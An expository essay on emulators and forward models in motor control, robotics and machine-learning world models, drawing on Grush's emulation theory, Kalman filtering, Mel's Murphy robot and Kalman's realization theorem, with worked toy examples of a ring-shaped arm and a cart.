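# Forward models and emulators: what an internal world model simulates

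## What forward models and emulators are

An emulator is a device that reproduces how another system, the emulated system, responds to its inputs. Given that system's current state and a command, the emulator returns the system's next state or the next signal from the system's sensors. A flight simulator does this for an aircraft. Control engineers and neuroscientists usually call an emulator a "forward model". The philosopher Grush (2004), in *The emulation theory of representation*, treats the two terms as synonyms but prefers "emulator" because it is more descriptive. If the emulated system is also the one being controlled, engineers call it the plant, even when it is a body part such as an arm.

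Neuroscientists have looked for emulators in the brain since about 1970, mostly in work on movement. Roboticists build them, and machine learning researchers have revived them under the name "world models". In all three fields, it can be unclear what an emulator is a model of, even when it predicts an arm's behaviour very well.

### A controller with late feedback

The simplest reason to want an emulator is that sensory feedback arrives late. A visual signal takes about 30 milliseconds to reach the primary visual cortex and about 80 to reach the parietal cortex, according to *The Cerebro-Cerebellum as a Locus of Forward Model* (Tanaka, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2020), and nerve conduction takes from about 10 milliseconds in a shrew to about 100 in an elephant. A 2009 review, *Mechanisms of human cerebellar dysmetria*, puts sensorimotor delays at 50 to 400 milliseconds, depending on the sense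 and the situation. A fast reach lasts a few hundred milliseconds and a jump of the eyes typically less than 50, so feedback arrives after much of the movement is over.

Delayed feedback can make a controller overshoot its target and oscillate. Suppose a hand has to travel 10 centimetres, and at each time step the controller commands a move equal to the distance that seems to remain. With instant feedback, the hand arrives in one move. Now delay the feedback by one step. The first command takes the hand to 10, but the feedback still puts it at 0, so the controller commands another 10 and the hand lands at 20. The next feedback puts it at 10, so the hand stays where it is. The one after puts it at 20, so the controller moves it back. The hand goes through 10, 20, 20, 10, 0, 0 and repeats this cycle indefinitely. A controller that commanded a quarter of the apparent distance each time would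 settle on the target, but slowly. Tanaka and colleagues take the general rule from control engineering that feedback control oscillates once the delay is about as long as the time the controlled system itself needs to respond.

An emulator avoids this problem. The controller sends each command to the muscles and a copy of it, the efference copy, to the emulator. The emulator returns its prediction ("hand at 10") without waiting for signals from the nerves or eyes, so the controller's next command is zero. Grush calls this pseudo-closed-loop control because the controller uses feedback, but from the emulator rather than the body. It works as long as the emulator's predictions are accurate and arrive sooner than feedback from the arm.

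### States, observations and two directions of mapping

A system's state is what one must know about it now, besides its future inputs, to predict its future outputs. For a swinging forearm, the elbow's angle and angular velocity are usually enough. The angle alone is not, because the forearm could be moving through it in either direction. Each of these quantities is a state variable, and the set of all possible states is the system's state space.

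An observation is the signal that sensors produce from the state, and it is normally incomplete and slightly inaccurate. *An introduction to the main principles of emulation* (Grush, 2002) uses a pool table as an example. The state consists of the position and momentum of every ball. Cue strokes are predictable inputs, while air currents are noise. If the only sensor is a cheap video camera above the table, a single frame shows roughly where the balls are and almost nothing about where they are going. Grush calls the mapping from state to sensor signal "measurement".

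The forward mapping takes the current state and a command to the next state, following the direction of cause and effect. The body implements this mapping physically, and an emulator copies it. A controller needs the inverse mapping, which takes a goal state to the command that will produce it. When a good controller drives a body, the body reaches the goal state given to the controller.

Forward models pose an easier problem than inverse models. Kawato, Ohmae and colleagues (2020) point out in *50 years since the Marr, Ito, and Albus models of the cerebellum* that each action has one result, but many actions can have the same result. Many combinations of shoulder and elbow movement bring a hand to the same cup, so an inverse model has to choose one of them and a forward model doesn't. A forward model is also easier to learn. Its error signal is the difference between the predicted movement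 and the real one, whereas the brain isn't given an ideal motor command to compare its own with. Jordan and Rumelhart coined the term "forward" in 1992 to distinguish these models from inverse ones.

### Filtering noise: the Kalman filter

Real feedback does arrive eventually, and throwing it away would be foolish. It is noisy, though, and the emulator's predictions drift. The Kalman filter, a standard method in signal processing, combines the two. In Grush's simplified notation the state r changes as

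r(t) = V r(t−1) + e(t) + n(t),

where the matrix V describes how the system evolves when left alone, e is the predictable push on it (in a control setting, the command) and n is unpredictable disturbance. The sensors deliver

S(t) = O r(t) + m(t),

where O is the measurement and m is sensor noise. The filter keeps its own estimate of r and updates it in two steps. It first predicts, by applying V and e to its last estimate. Then it corrects, by comparing the signal that the prediction would produce with the signal that came in, and moving the estimate some fraction of the way towards closing the gap. That fraction is the Kalman gain.

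Grush's example is a ship's navigation team with a map. He gives no figures, so the ones here are made up, and the ship is assumed to sail in a straight line. The team's last estimate was that the ship was 40 kilometres from port. At its present engine speed it travels 10 kilometres between position fixes, so the team predicts that it is now 50 kilometres from port. The crew then take bearings on landmarks, which are angles, and use the map to work out that these angles correspond to a position 53 kilometres from port.

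The correction gives more weight to the source that tends to be more accurate. If the prediction is typically off by 1 kilometre and the bearings by 2, their variances are the squares of these errors, 1 and 4. The weight on the observation is the prediction's share of the total variance, 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so the corrected position is 50 + 0.2 × (53 − 50) = 50.6. Its variance is 0.8, lower than that of either source alone, which is why it helps to combine them. The next cycle starts from 50.6 and predicts 60.6.

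In strong and changeable currents, the prediction might be off by 4 kilometres instead of 1. Its variance is then 16, the weight rises to 16/20 = 0.8, and the corrected position is 52.4. Grush admits that real navigators don't calculate any of this, and he considers them often good but seldom optimal. Likewise, he thinks the brain has the same predict-and-correct structure, but his claim doesn't require it to use the optimal weights.

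### Running the emulator off-line

When the weight on the sensory signal is at its maximum, the prediction has no effect, and the result is ordinary feedback control. At zero, the emulator gets no correction from the sensors and runs only on its own predictions and the efference copies, as in the pseudo-closed-loop scheme. If the brain also keeps the commands from reaching the muscles, the emulator produces a mock sensory signal for a movement that never happens. On Grush's account, this is motor imagery, and it lets an animal or robot try out several actions and carry out only the best.

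Some researchers hold that imagery needs no emulator, only the motor areas of the brain working while disconnected from the body. Grush objects that a motor plan is a sequence of commands or joint angles, while an imagined movement is a sequence of mock feelings in the limb, so something has to turn the plan into those feelings. He compares the rival view to a pilot who moves her hands and feet without being connected to an aircraft or a simulator, and so gets no instrument readings. The argument seems sound, but it shows only that some mapping from commands to sensations must be present, not how that mapping works internally.

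An emulator also has to keep learning, because limbs grow and machine parts wear. Grush uses this to explain why some amputees cannot move their phantom limb at will. These patients have often had the real limb paralysed for a while before the amputation, and during that time their emulator would have learned that every command leads to the same unchanging sensation. However, this clinical pattern has exceptions, and Grush's source for it is a personal communication.

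### Lookup tables and articulated emulators

The definition so far covers only inputs and outputs. Grush writes that an emulator "implements the same (or very close) input-output function as the plant", and he describes two very different ways of doing this.

A lookup-table emulator stores a large number of past input-output sequences. When a command arrives, it finds the closest match and returns the output that followed. An articulated emulator has a component for each significant variable of the emulated system, and these components interact as the variables do. Grush imagines one group of neurons whose firing rate corresponds to the elbow angle, and another whose rate corresponds to the arm's angular inertia. Increasing the angle of the real arm increases its inertia, so in the emulator the first group excites the second.

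Two emulators can produce the same outputs even though they work differently inside. In a simple example, an elbow moves in steps of 10 degrees between 0 and 90, which gives it ten positions. The commands are bend, straighten and hold, and a sensor reports the angle after each one. There are 3⁵ = 243 possible sequences of five commands from each starting position, or 2,430 in all. One emulator stores all 2,430 with the reports that followed. Another stores only the current angle and adds 10, subtracts 10 or leaves it unchanged, stopping at 0 and 90. Both give the same reports for any five commands, but only the second has a part that corresponds to the elbow angle and changes with it.

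The table would fail on a sixth command, since it has no entry that long. But its owner could extend it to 7,290 entries, and the two devices would again give the same outputs. More output data of the same kind can't distinguish them, because a bigger table can match it. To tell them apart, one has to look inside them, or change something that the record does not cover, such as the weight of the forearm, and see what has to be relearned.

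None of this matters for steadying a movement, as Grush says. He assumes that the brain's emulators are more or less articulated and calls this an empirical question. There are also options between the two extremes.

### Where the idea comes from

In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Craik (1943) proposed that an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions, and can therefore try alternatives before acting. On this view, someone thinking about a bridge translates it into symbols, works on the symbols, and translates the result back. For Craik, a model is any physical system with a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates, in whatever respects are under consideration. His example is Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea. It adds up oscillations of various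 frequencies, and the sum follows the water level at a given place. The moving parts correspond to components of the tidal curve, and no part corresponds to the seabed or to a mass of water, so even in this example one can ask whether the machine models the tide or only the record of it.

The neuroscientist Masao Ito applied the idea of internal models to the cerebellum in 1970, and Grush credits him as the first to propose emulators for motor control. Kawato and colleagues agree that Ito proposed internal models which the cerebellum acquires by learning, but they show that his diagram for voluntary movement can be read as either a forward model or an inverse one. In 2004, Grush combined the control engineer's forward model and the Kalman filter in one scheme and applied it to movement, imagery and perception. By his own account, only the application to motor control had been robustly tested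 by then.

### Two senses of "world model"

In machine learning, "world model" usually means an emulator that a program has learned from data. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes it as an internal model that predicts how an environment changes over time and how the change depends on an agent's actions, and adds that it need not reproduce the world in full detail. *WoW* (2025) writes it as a forward mapping from the current state and action (plus, in that system, a higher-level plan) to the next state.

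The other sense concerns what a network represents internally, whether or not it predicts anything. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) imagine a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner by turning camera images into motor signals. By their definition, the network has a world model if its computation passes through an internal representation of something like the robot's place on a floor plan, and that representation is not a trivial consequence of the data or the task. The network doesn't need to predict the next image to qualify. A large enough lookup table would not qualify even if it predicted well, because it has no such representation.

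People easily move from the first sense to the second. According to *WoW*, training a model to minimise its prediction error forces it to internalise physical laws and the permanence of objects. That may be true for some networks and some data, but low prediction error alone can't establish it, because the lookup table for the elbow had no prediction error at all.

Knowing that an emulator is articulated isn't enough to identify the system it emulates, because its parts may correspond to the variables of more than one system. Suppose a camera is pointed at a robot arm, and a device predicts the next camera image from each motor command. The device's variables might be pixel brightnesses, as in Murphy, a robot from the 1980s. They might instead be joint angles, or positions and forces, with a further step that turns these into an image. All of these versions could give the same predictions,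 which leaves open what determines the system the device emulates and how anyone could find out.

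## Emulating the camera image or emulating the arm

### Murphy

Grush's main example of an emulator made of pixels is Murphy, a robot arm that Bartlett Mel built at the University of Illinois in the 1980s. Its task was to bring its hand to a target in view of a camera. *MURPHY* (Mel, 1988) describes an arm with a shoulder, an elbow and a wrist, all moving in one plane facing the camera. Mel stuck white spots on the arm and filtered the picture so that only the spots showed. The picture drives a grid of 64 by 64 units, each of which responds when a spot falls in its own small patch of the image.

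In Grush's account, every unit in the grid also receives signals from its neighbours and a copy of each motor command, such as "increase elbow angle". As the arm moves, each unit learns which combinations of these signals come just before it lights up, so the grid learns which image follows from a given image and command. The robot can then plan off-line, starting from one real image and letting each command turn the current image into the next. If the arm in the image hits an obstacle, the robot backs up and tries another route. Once it finds a clear path, it moves the real arm along it in one go. Nothing in the grid stands for the hand or the elbow, since the hand may light a unit at one moment and an obstacle may light the same unit later.

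Mel describes a different mechanism in his own papers. His robot has another 273 units, which code the angles of the three joints, and the imagined picture comes from these units, not from the previous picture. In training, the arm stepped through about 4,000 of its roughly one billion possible configurations, which took around an hour. At each stop, every lit unit in the grid stored the combination of the most active units for each joint. When that combination or a similar one recurs, the grid unit lights again, even with the camera off. Mel calls the resulting image sloppy but highly recognisable. To plan a reach, the program changes the joint angles a little, checks whether the imagined hand is closer to the target, and repeats.

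Mel's follow-up paper, *Further Explorations in Visually-Guided Reaching*, added obstacles. The program rejects any move that makes the imagined arm overlap an obstacle in the image, and it typically finds a way round in fewer than 100 imagined steps. No unit in the grid stands for the hand or the elbow, but this version also has 24 units outside the grid that represent the direction in which the hand is moving across the image. Mel's older program, VIPS, is closer to what Grush describes. It learned to predict how its motor commands would change its visual field, and used these predictions to rotate simulated wire-frame objects in imagination.

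Grush's argument doesn't depend on how the real Murphy worked, because the kind of robot he describes is possible. Here, a "pixel emulator" means a device that, like his version of Murphy, goes straight from one image to the next.

### Two systems in one loop

A control loop that runs through an arm and a camera contains two systems that an emulator could copy. The first is the camera's grid of pixels. Given a pattern of lit pixels and a command, the next pattern follows in a regular way, so a device can learn the rule. The second is the arm in its workspace, which follows the laws of mechanics. The pixels behave regularly only because the arm does. With a heavier arm, or one made of rubber, the same commands would produce a different series of images. But both systems are regular, and Grush concludes that both are legitimate to emulate.

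A pixel emulator needs only a rule for going from one image to the next, because its state is already an image. An arm emulator predicts the state of the arm, so it also needs a measurement step that turns that state into an image, as the camera does.

According to Grush, the system a device emulates depends on "the number and nature of the state variables making up the emulator" and on the laws by which they change. A device with 4,096 variables that each behave like the brightness of one patch of the picture emulates the picture, while a device with three variables that behave like joint angles emulates the arm.

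By this criterion, Mel's real robot mostly emulates the arm. It plans by changing three joint angles, which a learned table turns into a picture. The rule for changing the angles is trivial, because the motors take each joint to the commanded angle and Mel left out inertia and other dynamics. The obstacles and the target, however, exist only as marks on the grid. The robot therefore emulates its arm as an arm and the rest of its workspace as a picture, which suggests that the choice can differ for different parts of a scene.

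State variables are easy to count, but Grush's phrase also includes their "nature", which is harder to determine. It is clear in his version of Murphy, because the units that produce the imagined picture are the same units that receive the picture from the camera. When an emulator's variables are separate from the sensors, we have to explain what makes one of them represent an elbow angle.

### A ring of eight cells

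The difference is easier to see in a much simpler robot, whose arm tip moves round a ring of eight cells numbered 0 to 7. Its camera records each cell as one pixel. The commands are "clockwise", which moves the tip up one number (with 0 after 7), "anticlockwise", which moves it down one, and "hold".

The arm emulator for this robot stores one variable, the position of the tip, which has 8 possible values. On "clockwise", it adds 1 to the position and lights the pixel with that number. The pixel emulator stores eight on/off variables, one for each pixel, so it has 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns. On "clockwise", every pixel takes the value that the pixel before it had, which shifts the pattern one place round the ring.

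If the tip is in cell 2 and the command is "clockwise", the arm emulator changes the tip's position from 2 to 3 and lights pixel 3. The pixel emulator shifts its one lit pixel from 2 to 3. The two also agree for every other cell and command, so they make identical predictions while the robot runs normally.

The difference shows up in patterns that the robot never produces. Only 8 of the 256 patterns have exactly one lit pixel. Suppose an experimenter switches on pixels 1 and 4 in the pixel emulator and gives the command "clockwise". The emulator moves both, to 2 and 5. The experimenter can't run the same test on the arm emulator because, like the real arm, it can have only one position at a time.

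A learned pixel emulator might not pass this test so clearly. Its training would have included only the 8 patterns with one lit pixel, and shifting the whole pattern is just one of the rules that fit them. A rule must also assign a next pattern to each of the other 248, and the training data allow any of the 256 patterns in each case. That leaves 256²⁴⁸ rules, or about 10⁵⁹⁷, for the command "clockwise" alone. One of them switches all the pixels off whenever two are lit. So although Grush's criterion refers to the laws governing the variables, ordinary experience with this robot determines those laws for only 8 patterns. If we ignore the other 248, the pixel emulator is equivalent to the arm emulator under a change of coordinates.

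### Covering two of the cells

If a cover hides cells 3 and 4, the camera sends a blank frame when the tip is in either of them, so the 8 positions produce only 7 different images. The arm emulator only has to stop lighting a pixel for positions 3 and 4. Its position variable works as before.

A pixel emulator whose state is only the current frame must now make mistakes. When the frame is blank and the command is "clockwise", the tip could be in cell 3 or cell 4. If it is in cell 3, it moves to cell 4 and the next frame is also blank. If it is in cell 4, it comes out from under the cover and pixel 5 lights up. The emulator has the same input in both cases, so it makes the same prediction, which must be wrong in one of them. If the tip moves steadily clockwise, the emulator makes one wrong prediction in every lap of eight steps.

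That may be tolerable while the camera supplies a fresh frame after each step, but the mistakes build up when the emulator runs off-line. If its rule is that a blank frame follows a blank frame, the imagined tip goes under the cover and never comes out. If its rule is that pixel 5 lights up after a blank frame, the tip comes out a step early. Each imagined lap then takes seven steps instead of eight, so the imagined tip gets one step further ahead of the real one with every lap.

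Memory can fix this if the emulator keeps one extra variable, with two values, for which of the covered cells the tip is in, and updates it after each command. Storing the last few frames and commands isn't enough, because the tip can hold still under the cover for longer than any fixed number of frames, and by then the record of how it went in is gone. No pixel shows the extra variable, and an emulator that has it goes through eight states in the same order as the arm does.

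The covered cells show that the current image is not a complete state. They don't prove that the improved device emulates the arm, because someone could still describe the extra variable as a pixel, namely the one the camera would record if the cover were transparent.

### How common is the problem?

In a commentary on Grush's article, the vision researcher Mark Wexler calls this problem "sensory aliasing" and argues that it affects nearly all of vision. A given image and motor command can usually lead to many different next images. The two exceptions he allows are turning an object about the line of sight, which only rotates its picture, and turning the eye in its socket, which only moves the picture across the retina. In Grush's example, a creature steps sideways in front of a white cube, and its pixel emulator uses a shifting rule like the one on the ring. Wexler objects that the cube's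 image also changes shape as the creature moves. This change depends on the cube's three-dimensional form, and many different objects could have produced the first image.

Wexler goes further and suggests that all of the brain's predictors are of the more general kind, which emulate the surroundings. Such an emulator would also handle the two exceptions, so it would be odd for the brain to have a separate pixel emulator just for them. His argument about missing information is convincing, at least for emulators without memory. His appeal to simplicity is weaker, because a crude prediction can be worth having if it is quick and takes little computation. Barbara Webb, who works on insect behaviour and robots, makes this point about flies in another commentary. A fly has to tell the visual motion caused by its own turning from motion caused by a gust of wind. An exact prediction would require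 a model of its muscles, wings, eyes and surroundings, but she suggests that scaling the strength of the turning signal might be good enough.

Even with no cover on the ring, a second bright object causes the same problem. Suppose a bright obstacle stays in one cell, and pixels 1 and 4 are lit. If the tip is in cell 1, "clockwise" should give pixels 2 and 4. If the tip is in cell 4, it should give pixels 1 and 5. The shifting rule gives 2 and 5, which is wrong either way. No other rule for predicting the next image from the current one can be right in both cases, because the 8 × 7 = 56 ways to place the tip and the obstacle in different cells produce only 28 images, each of which fits two arrangements.

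Oswald Wiener and Thomas Raab raise a general version of this objection in their commentary. They say that Mel's grid succeeds because only one thing in the picture moves, and that it would be impossible to transform the picture correctly if several flexible objects moved independently in three dimensions. "Impossible" seems too strong, since a better camera might show the hand and the obstacle in different colours. But they are right about the plain ring, and the robot Grush describes would have the same problem if its arm and obstacles looked alike. Mel's actual design avoids the problem because it generates the image of the arm from the joint angles and keeps the obstacles on the grid as separate marks.

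### Modal and amodal emulators

Grush calls an emulator modal if it simulates the signal from one sense, or modality, and amodal if it simulates the body and its surroundings. For a person looking around a room, a modal emulator's variables would be something like points of light on the retina, while an amodal emulator's would be objects and surfaces, with their sizes, shapes, movements and distances from the person.

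An amodal emulator can track things that currently produce no signal. Grush mentions an object that passes behind a creature as the creature turns and then comes back into view on the other side, and a predator that has gone behind a rock. A group of neurons could keep firing for the hidden predator, and other parts of the brain could respond to that firing directly, whereas a mental picture of the scene would show them only the rock.

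Several senses can also share one amodal emulator. Suppose cell 3 on the ring contains a switch that clicks when the tip arrives. The arm emulator can predict the click from its existing state if it has a second measurement rule, which returns a click when the position changes to 3. The sound can also correct the emulator's estimate of the position. If the tip has just gone under the cover and the emulator has lost track of which side it entered from, the camera can't help, but a click shows that the tip is in cell 3 and silence shows that it is in cell 4. A pixel emulator and a separate click emulator would share no variable through which the sound could correct the predicted image.

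The third advantage concerns goals. A feedback controller compares its goal with its feedback, so both must be in the same format, and if the feedback is an image, the goal must be one too. Grush says that such a system controls its sensations, and that its task is to make its input look a certain way. With the cover in place, such a controller can't be given the goal of stopping in cell 4, because the target image would be a blank frame, which stopping in cell 3 would match just as well. A controller that reads the position variable can be given this goal. Grush uses this difference to distinguish sensation from perception. On his account, a system perceives when its goals and its feedback both concern objects in its surroundings.

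The drawback is that, to correct an amodal emulator, a system has to work backwards from the signal to the state of the world that caused it. A modal emulator doesn't need this step. The step is easy for six of the cells on the ring, but it is the central problem in real vision. Grush admits that it is what most researchers mean by perception and that he says next to nothing about it. He shows where the step belongs in the design, but not how a brain could carry it out. He also points out that a system could run a modal and an amodal emulator side by side and use both predictions to interpret the incoming signal.

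Valérie Gaveau, Michel Desmurget and Pierre Baraduc doubt in their commentary that the brain has an amodal emulator, because adaptation in one sense often stays in that sense. After someone has stared at a waterfall, for instance, stationary objects seem to move, but this illusion doesn't carry over to the other senses. It should carry over if the adaptation changed a model that all the senses share.

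One possible reply uses the ring. If somebody knocks the camera so that each pixel now sees the neighbouring cell, the rule for turning positions into pixels has to change, but the rules for moving the tip and for the click stay the same. An amodal emulator with a separate measurement for each sense could therefore adapt in one sense only. The waterfall illusion is evidence against an amodal emulator only if the adaptation takes place in the part the senses share, and the commentary doesn't establish that it does. But if any failure of adaptation to transfer between senses can be attributed to measurement, such failures can't support the amodal emulator either.

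Gaveau and her colleagues also ask what tissue could be common to tasks as different as guiding a hand and working out where another person will look. Grush answers that the tasks need not share any. He claims that the brain uses the same strategy in many places, but that the emulators may be entirely separate. This makes his theory easier to defend, but it also makes evidence for an arm emulator in one part of the brain little help in determining what an emulator elsewhere is tracking.

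### Does the pixel emulator represent the arm?

Grush presents his theory as an account of representation, but several commentators doubted that running a simulation is enough to represent anything. He replied that something is a representation if and only if some system uses it to stand for something else. A chess player may try out moves on a second board to avoid disturbing the real one, and the second board then represents the game. An orange sticker on the right button of an answering machine is also useful, but its owner doesn't use it in place of anything, so it represents nothing in this sense. The brain's motor areas use an emulator as the chess player uses the second board. They send it the commands that they would otherwise send to the body, so it represents the body.

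This test and the count of state variables give different answers about what the pixel emulator represents. During planning, the robot sends arm commands to the emulator instead of the arm, so the emulator seems to represent the arm, or at least the arm and the camera together. But its state variables are those of the picture. The two answers are compatible if the first is about the whole device and the second about its parts, since a device can stand in for an arm even if no part of it represents the elbow.

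However, use alone doesn't determine which system a device emulates. On the uncovered ring, a controller could use either emulator in the same way, sending the same three commands and getting the same picture back. Its use would differ only when it needed something missing from the picture, such as when its goal was to stop in cell 4 under the cover.

Two other commentators, Stojanov and Bickhard, challenge Grush to explain what makes an emulator's states represent anything. If the controller has to interpret them, it must already be able to represent things, so the explanation is circular. Grush replies that using something is not the same as interpreting it, and that "use" can be an ordinary physical coupling between controller and emulator. He also rejects the idea that evolutionary history gives brain states their meaning. He says that even if he turned out to have been built in a laboratory,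 he would still be representing his surroundings.

If a physical coupling is enough, though, very simple devices might qualify, and Webb asks how crude an emulator can be. In locusts, a signal from the motor areas suppresses vision during rapid movements. It sits where an emulator would in the control diagram, but it seems wrong to her to call it an internal model. In crickets, a similar signal matches the timing of the insect's own bursts of sound, so it carries some detail about the coming sound. Webb considers several possible requirements, such as predicting more than one aspect of the signal or being able to run off-line, and suggests that there is a continuum. At the far end, a high-level command might be just a goal and a high-level perception just a report that the goal has been reached, so an emulator could make its prediction by copying the goal.

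Running off-line is probably the best candidate for Grush's purposes, because one thing most clearly stands in for another when the other is absent. The chess player's second board is useful before the player makes any move, whereas the locust's signal is useful only with the movement it accompanies.

The philosopher Francisco Calvo Garzón argues that, depending on how the emulator works inside, Grush may have a theory of representation or only a theory of "applied forces", in which one physical state pushes the system into the next. He argues that thoughts can jump, whereas a limb has to pass through every position between its start and its end. If Grush's emulators change only smoothly, like limbs, they can't account for thinking, and Grush may have to fall back on something like lookup tables, which Calvo Garzón considers biologically unpromising. If they can jump, they may have to work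 like the "dynamic fields" of other researchers, in which activity dies away at one place and appears at another. Calvo Garzón complains that those researchers call something a representation when they mean only that sensory input has become neural output.

Grush replies that the dilemma arises only if the brain has a single kind of emulator. It may have several, some of which change smoothly while others jump, and they don't all have to be articulated. This answers the worry about jumping, but Grush still has to rely on his test of use to answer the complaint that "representation" has become an empty word.

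### Matching parts to parts

Like the lookup table for the elbow, a much smaller emulator can work without parts that match the arm's. An emulator for the ring could store two counts, one that goes up by 1 with each "clockwise" command and one that goes up by 1 with each "anticlockwise" command. Both return to 0 after 7. If the tip starts at cell 0 with both counts at 0, seven clockwise commands and two anticlockwise ones leave the counts at 7 and 2, and the difference, 5, is the cell the tip is in. The predictions are perfect, although neither count corresponds to anything in the arm. The emulator has 64 internal states for 8 positions, and only the difference between the counts tracks the tip's position.

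An emulator may add variables that no sensor measures, such as the force on a moving object, and these can make its predictions more general. In his commentary, Peter Gärdenfors says it doesn't matter much whether an added variable has a counterpart in the world, as long as the resulting control signals are right. This seems correct for control, but good control isn't enough to show what a device represents.

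Many philosophers have thought that the extra ingredient is shared structure. A map represents a city because the places on the map are related to each other as the places in the city are. The standard worry is that shared structure is too easy to find. The mathematician Max Newman, criticizing Bertrand Russell in 1928, pointed out that given enough objects, one can always define relations among them with any structure one likes. By that standard, almost anything could be a map of almost anything else with the same number of parts.

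There are 8! = 40,320 ways to pair the states of any device with eight distinct states with the eight positions of the tip on the ring, so a pairing alone means nothing. If the command "clockwise" must also take each state to the one paired with the next position, at most 8 pairings remain, one for each starting point. If each state must also light the correct pixel, at most 1 remains, and most devices have none. A clock with eight marks on its dial would match an arm that always moves clockwise, but it would fail on the first "anticlockwise" or "hold". The worry is therefore serious if shared structure is the only requirement, but much less serious if the device must also respond correctly to every command and produce the correct output.

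Philosophers who defend structural representation add requirements of this sort. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, require that the similarity itself be a cause of success, so that damaging it makes the system do worse. On the ring, if a fault makes the arm emulator skip from 2 to 4, a plan for getting from cell 2 to cell 5 will contain two steps instead of three, and the real tip will stop in cell 4. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, requires that the system exploit the correspondence in carrying out its tasks. Unlike Grush, he lets the system's evolutionary or learning history help determine what those tasks are.

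These accounts are partly a response to William Ramsey, who argued in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that anyone who calls an internal state a representation must explain how it functions as one, beyond causing other states. He thought that maps and models could meet this demand but that detectors, which merely react when something is present, could not. In *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, Facchin (2021) replies that the distinction fails because some detectors have every feature that the most demanding structural account requires. A thermometer illustrates how this could be. Its column rises with the temperature, so its states come in the same order as the temperatures, and a heating system that relies on it would do worse if they didn't. Facchin concludes that if detectors are only links in a causal chain, structural representations are too.

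Unlike an ordinary thermometer, an emulator goes through a series of states in response to commands while the thing it normally tracks stays put. Whether that makes it a representation is partly a question about how to use the word, and answering it wouldn't show which variables are inside a given emulator. Even the single surviving pairing on the ring leaves open a choice between cell, pixel and angle. When the arm emulator's variable has the value 5, the tip is in cell 5 and, with the cover off, pixel 5 is lit. If the arm turns about the centre of the ring and its angle is zero at cell 0, the angle is 225 degrees. The pairing matches the variable to all three because they always change together in this robot.

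## What input and output reveal about the state inside

The arm emulator on the ring has only one variable. An emulator with two or more, such as one for a cart on a track, raises a further problem because it can mix them.

### Three emulators of one cart

The cart has a position p and a velocity v, and it rolls without friction. At each step a motor gives it a push u, and a sensor reports its position. With a prime for the value at the next step, the cart obeys

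p' = p + v and v' = v + u, with output p.

The velocity emulator copies these equations. The forecast emulator stores a, the cart's position, and b, its next position if nobody pushes. Since b equals p + v, the difference b − a equals v, and the next value of b is p' + v' = b + (b − a) + u. The forecast emulator therefore follows

a' = b and b' = 2b − a + u, with output a.

(In these equations a push changes the velocity first and the position one step later, so b is right even if somebody does push.) The sum-and-difference emulator stores c = p + v and d = p − v. Its rules look odd, but they follow from the cart's equations in the same way:

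c' = 1.5c − 0.5d + u and d' = 0.5c + 0.5d − u, with output (c + d)/2.

Suppose the cart starts at position 0 with velocity 1, and the pushes are 0, 1 and 0.

| Step | Push | p, v | a, b | c, d | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 4 | 4, 0 | 2 |
| 3 | | 4, 2 | 4, 6 | 6, 2 | 4 |

All three emulators return 0, 1, 2, 4, and they would agree for any other series of pushes. The forecast emulator has no velocity variable, and the sum-and-difference emulator has neither a velocity nor a position variable. Velocity can still be calculated from their variables, as b − a in the first and half of c − d in the second, but b can also be calculated from the velocity emulator's variables, as p + v. The outputs therefore give no reason to call one pair of variables real and another pair a calculation.

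### Kalman's theorem

Every linear system allows this kind of rewriting. Let x be the list of state variables, u the inputs and y the outputs, so that

x' = Ax + Bu, y = Cx,

where the matrices A, B and C hold the system's constants. For the cart, x is the pair (p, v), the rows of A are (1, 1) and (0, 1), B is (0, 1) and C is (1, 0). Now choose any invertible matrix T and store z = Tx instead of x. Because x = T⁻¹z, the new variables obey

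z' = TAT⁻¹z + TBu, y = CT⁻¹z,

and y is the same as before. For the forecast emulator, the rows of T are (1, 0) and (1, 1). For the sum-and-difference emulator, they are (1, 1) and (1, −1). There are infinitely many other choices.

Engineers often test a system by starting it at rest, giving it a single push of size 1 and recording the outputs. These are CB, CAB, CA²B and so on, which for the cart are 0, 1, 2 and so on. The rewritten system gives the same outputs. For example, CAB becomes CT⁻¹ · TAT⁻¹ · TB, which reduces to CAB because each T⁻¹ cancels the T next to it. The response to any other series of pushes is a sum of shifted and scaled copies of this one, so further experiments from rest add no information.

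Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, asked how far a record of inputs and outputs determines the system that produced it. He calls any set of equations that reproduces the record a realization. He states that if the system's constants don't change over time, all realizations with the fewest possible state variables are the same up to an invertible linear change of variables, T. The record therefore determines an emulator with that minimum number of variables, except for the choice of T.

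*Minimal Realizations* (Frazzoli, 2011) proves that, for systems that move in steps, a realization is minimal in this sense exactly when it is reachable and observable. "Reachable" means that some series of pushes leads from rest to any given state. "Observable" means that any two different states eventually lead to different outputs under the same pushes. If two minimal emulators receive the same pushes from rest, we can pair the states in which they end. Each state gets exactly one partner. It has at least one because pushes can reach every state, and it can't have two because both would have to produce the same outputs under all later pushes, which observability rules out. Since both systems are linear, the pairing is also linear, and a linear one-to-one pairing is an invertible matrix, which is T.

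A minimal emulator can omit real parts of the system. Suppose the motor also turns a flywheel that has no effect on the cart. The flywheel's speed is unobservable because it never affects the position reading. Or suppose the track could slope but has always been level. A slope would affect the cart's motion, but it is unreachable because no push can tilt the track. The smallest emulator that fits the record has no variable for either. In *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, Gilbert (1963) wrote that many stability analyses were faulty because engineers treated an input-output formula, which can omit such variables, as a full description of the machine.

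Grush identified what a device emulates by the number and nature of its state variables and the laws they follow. For minimal linear emulators, input-output behaviour determines the number of state variables but not their nature. It also determines the eigenvalues of A, which set how fast the system's natural motions grow, fade or oscillate.

Even the number of variables is fixed only because the emulators are linear. An engineer could pack the cart's position and velocity into one variable by alternating their digits, so that position 12 and velocity 34 become 1324. The emulator would unpack the digits, do the calculation and pack them again, and its outputs would still be perfect. Requiring the emulator's internal rules to be smooth excludes this trick, but we can't tell from the outputs whether they are smooth.

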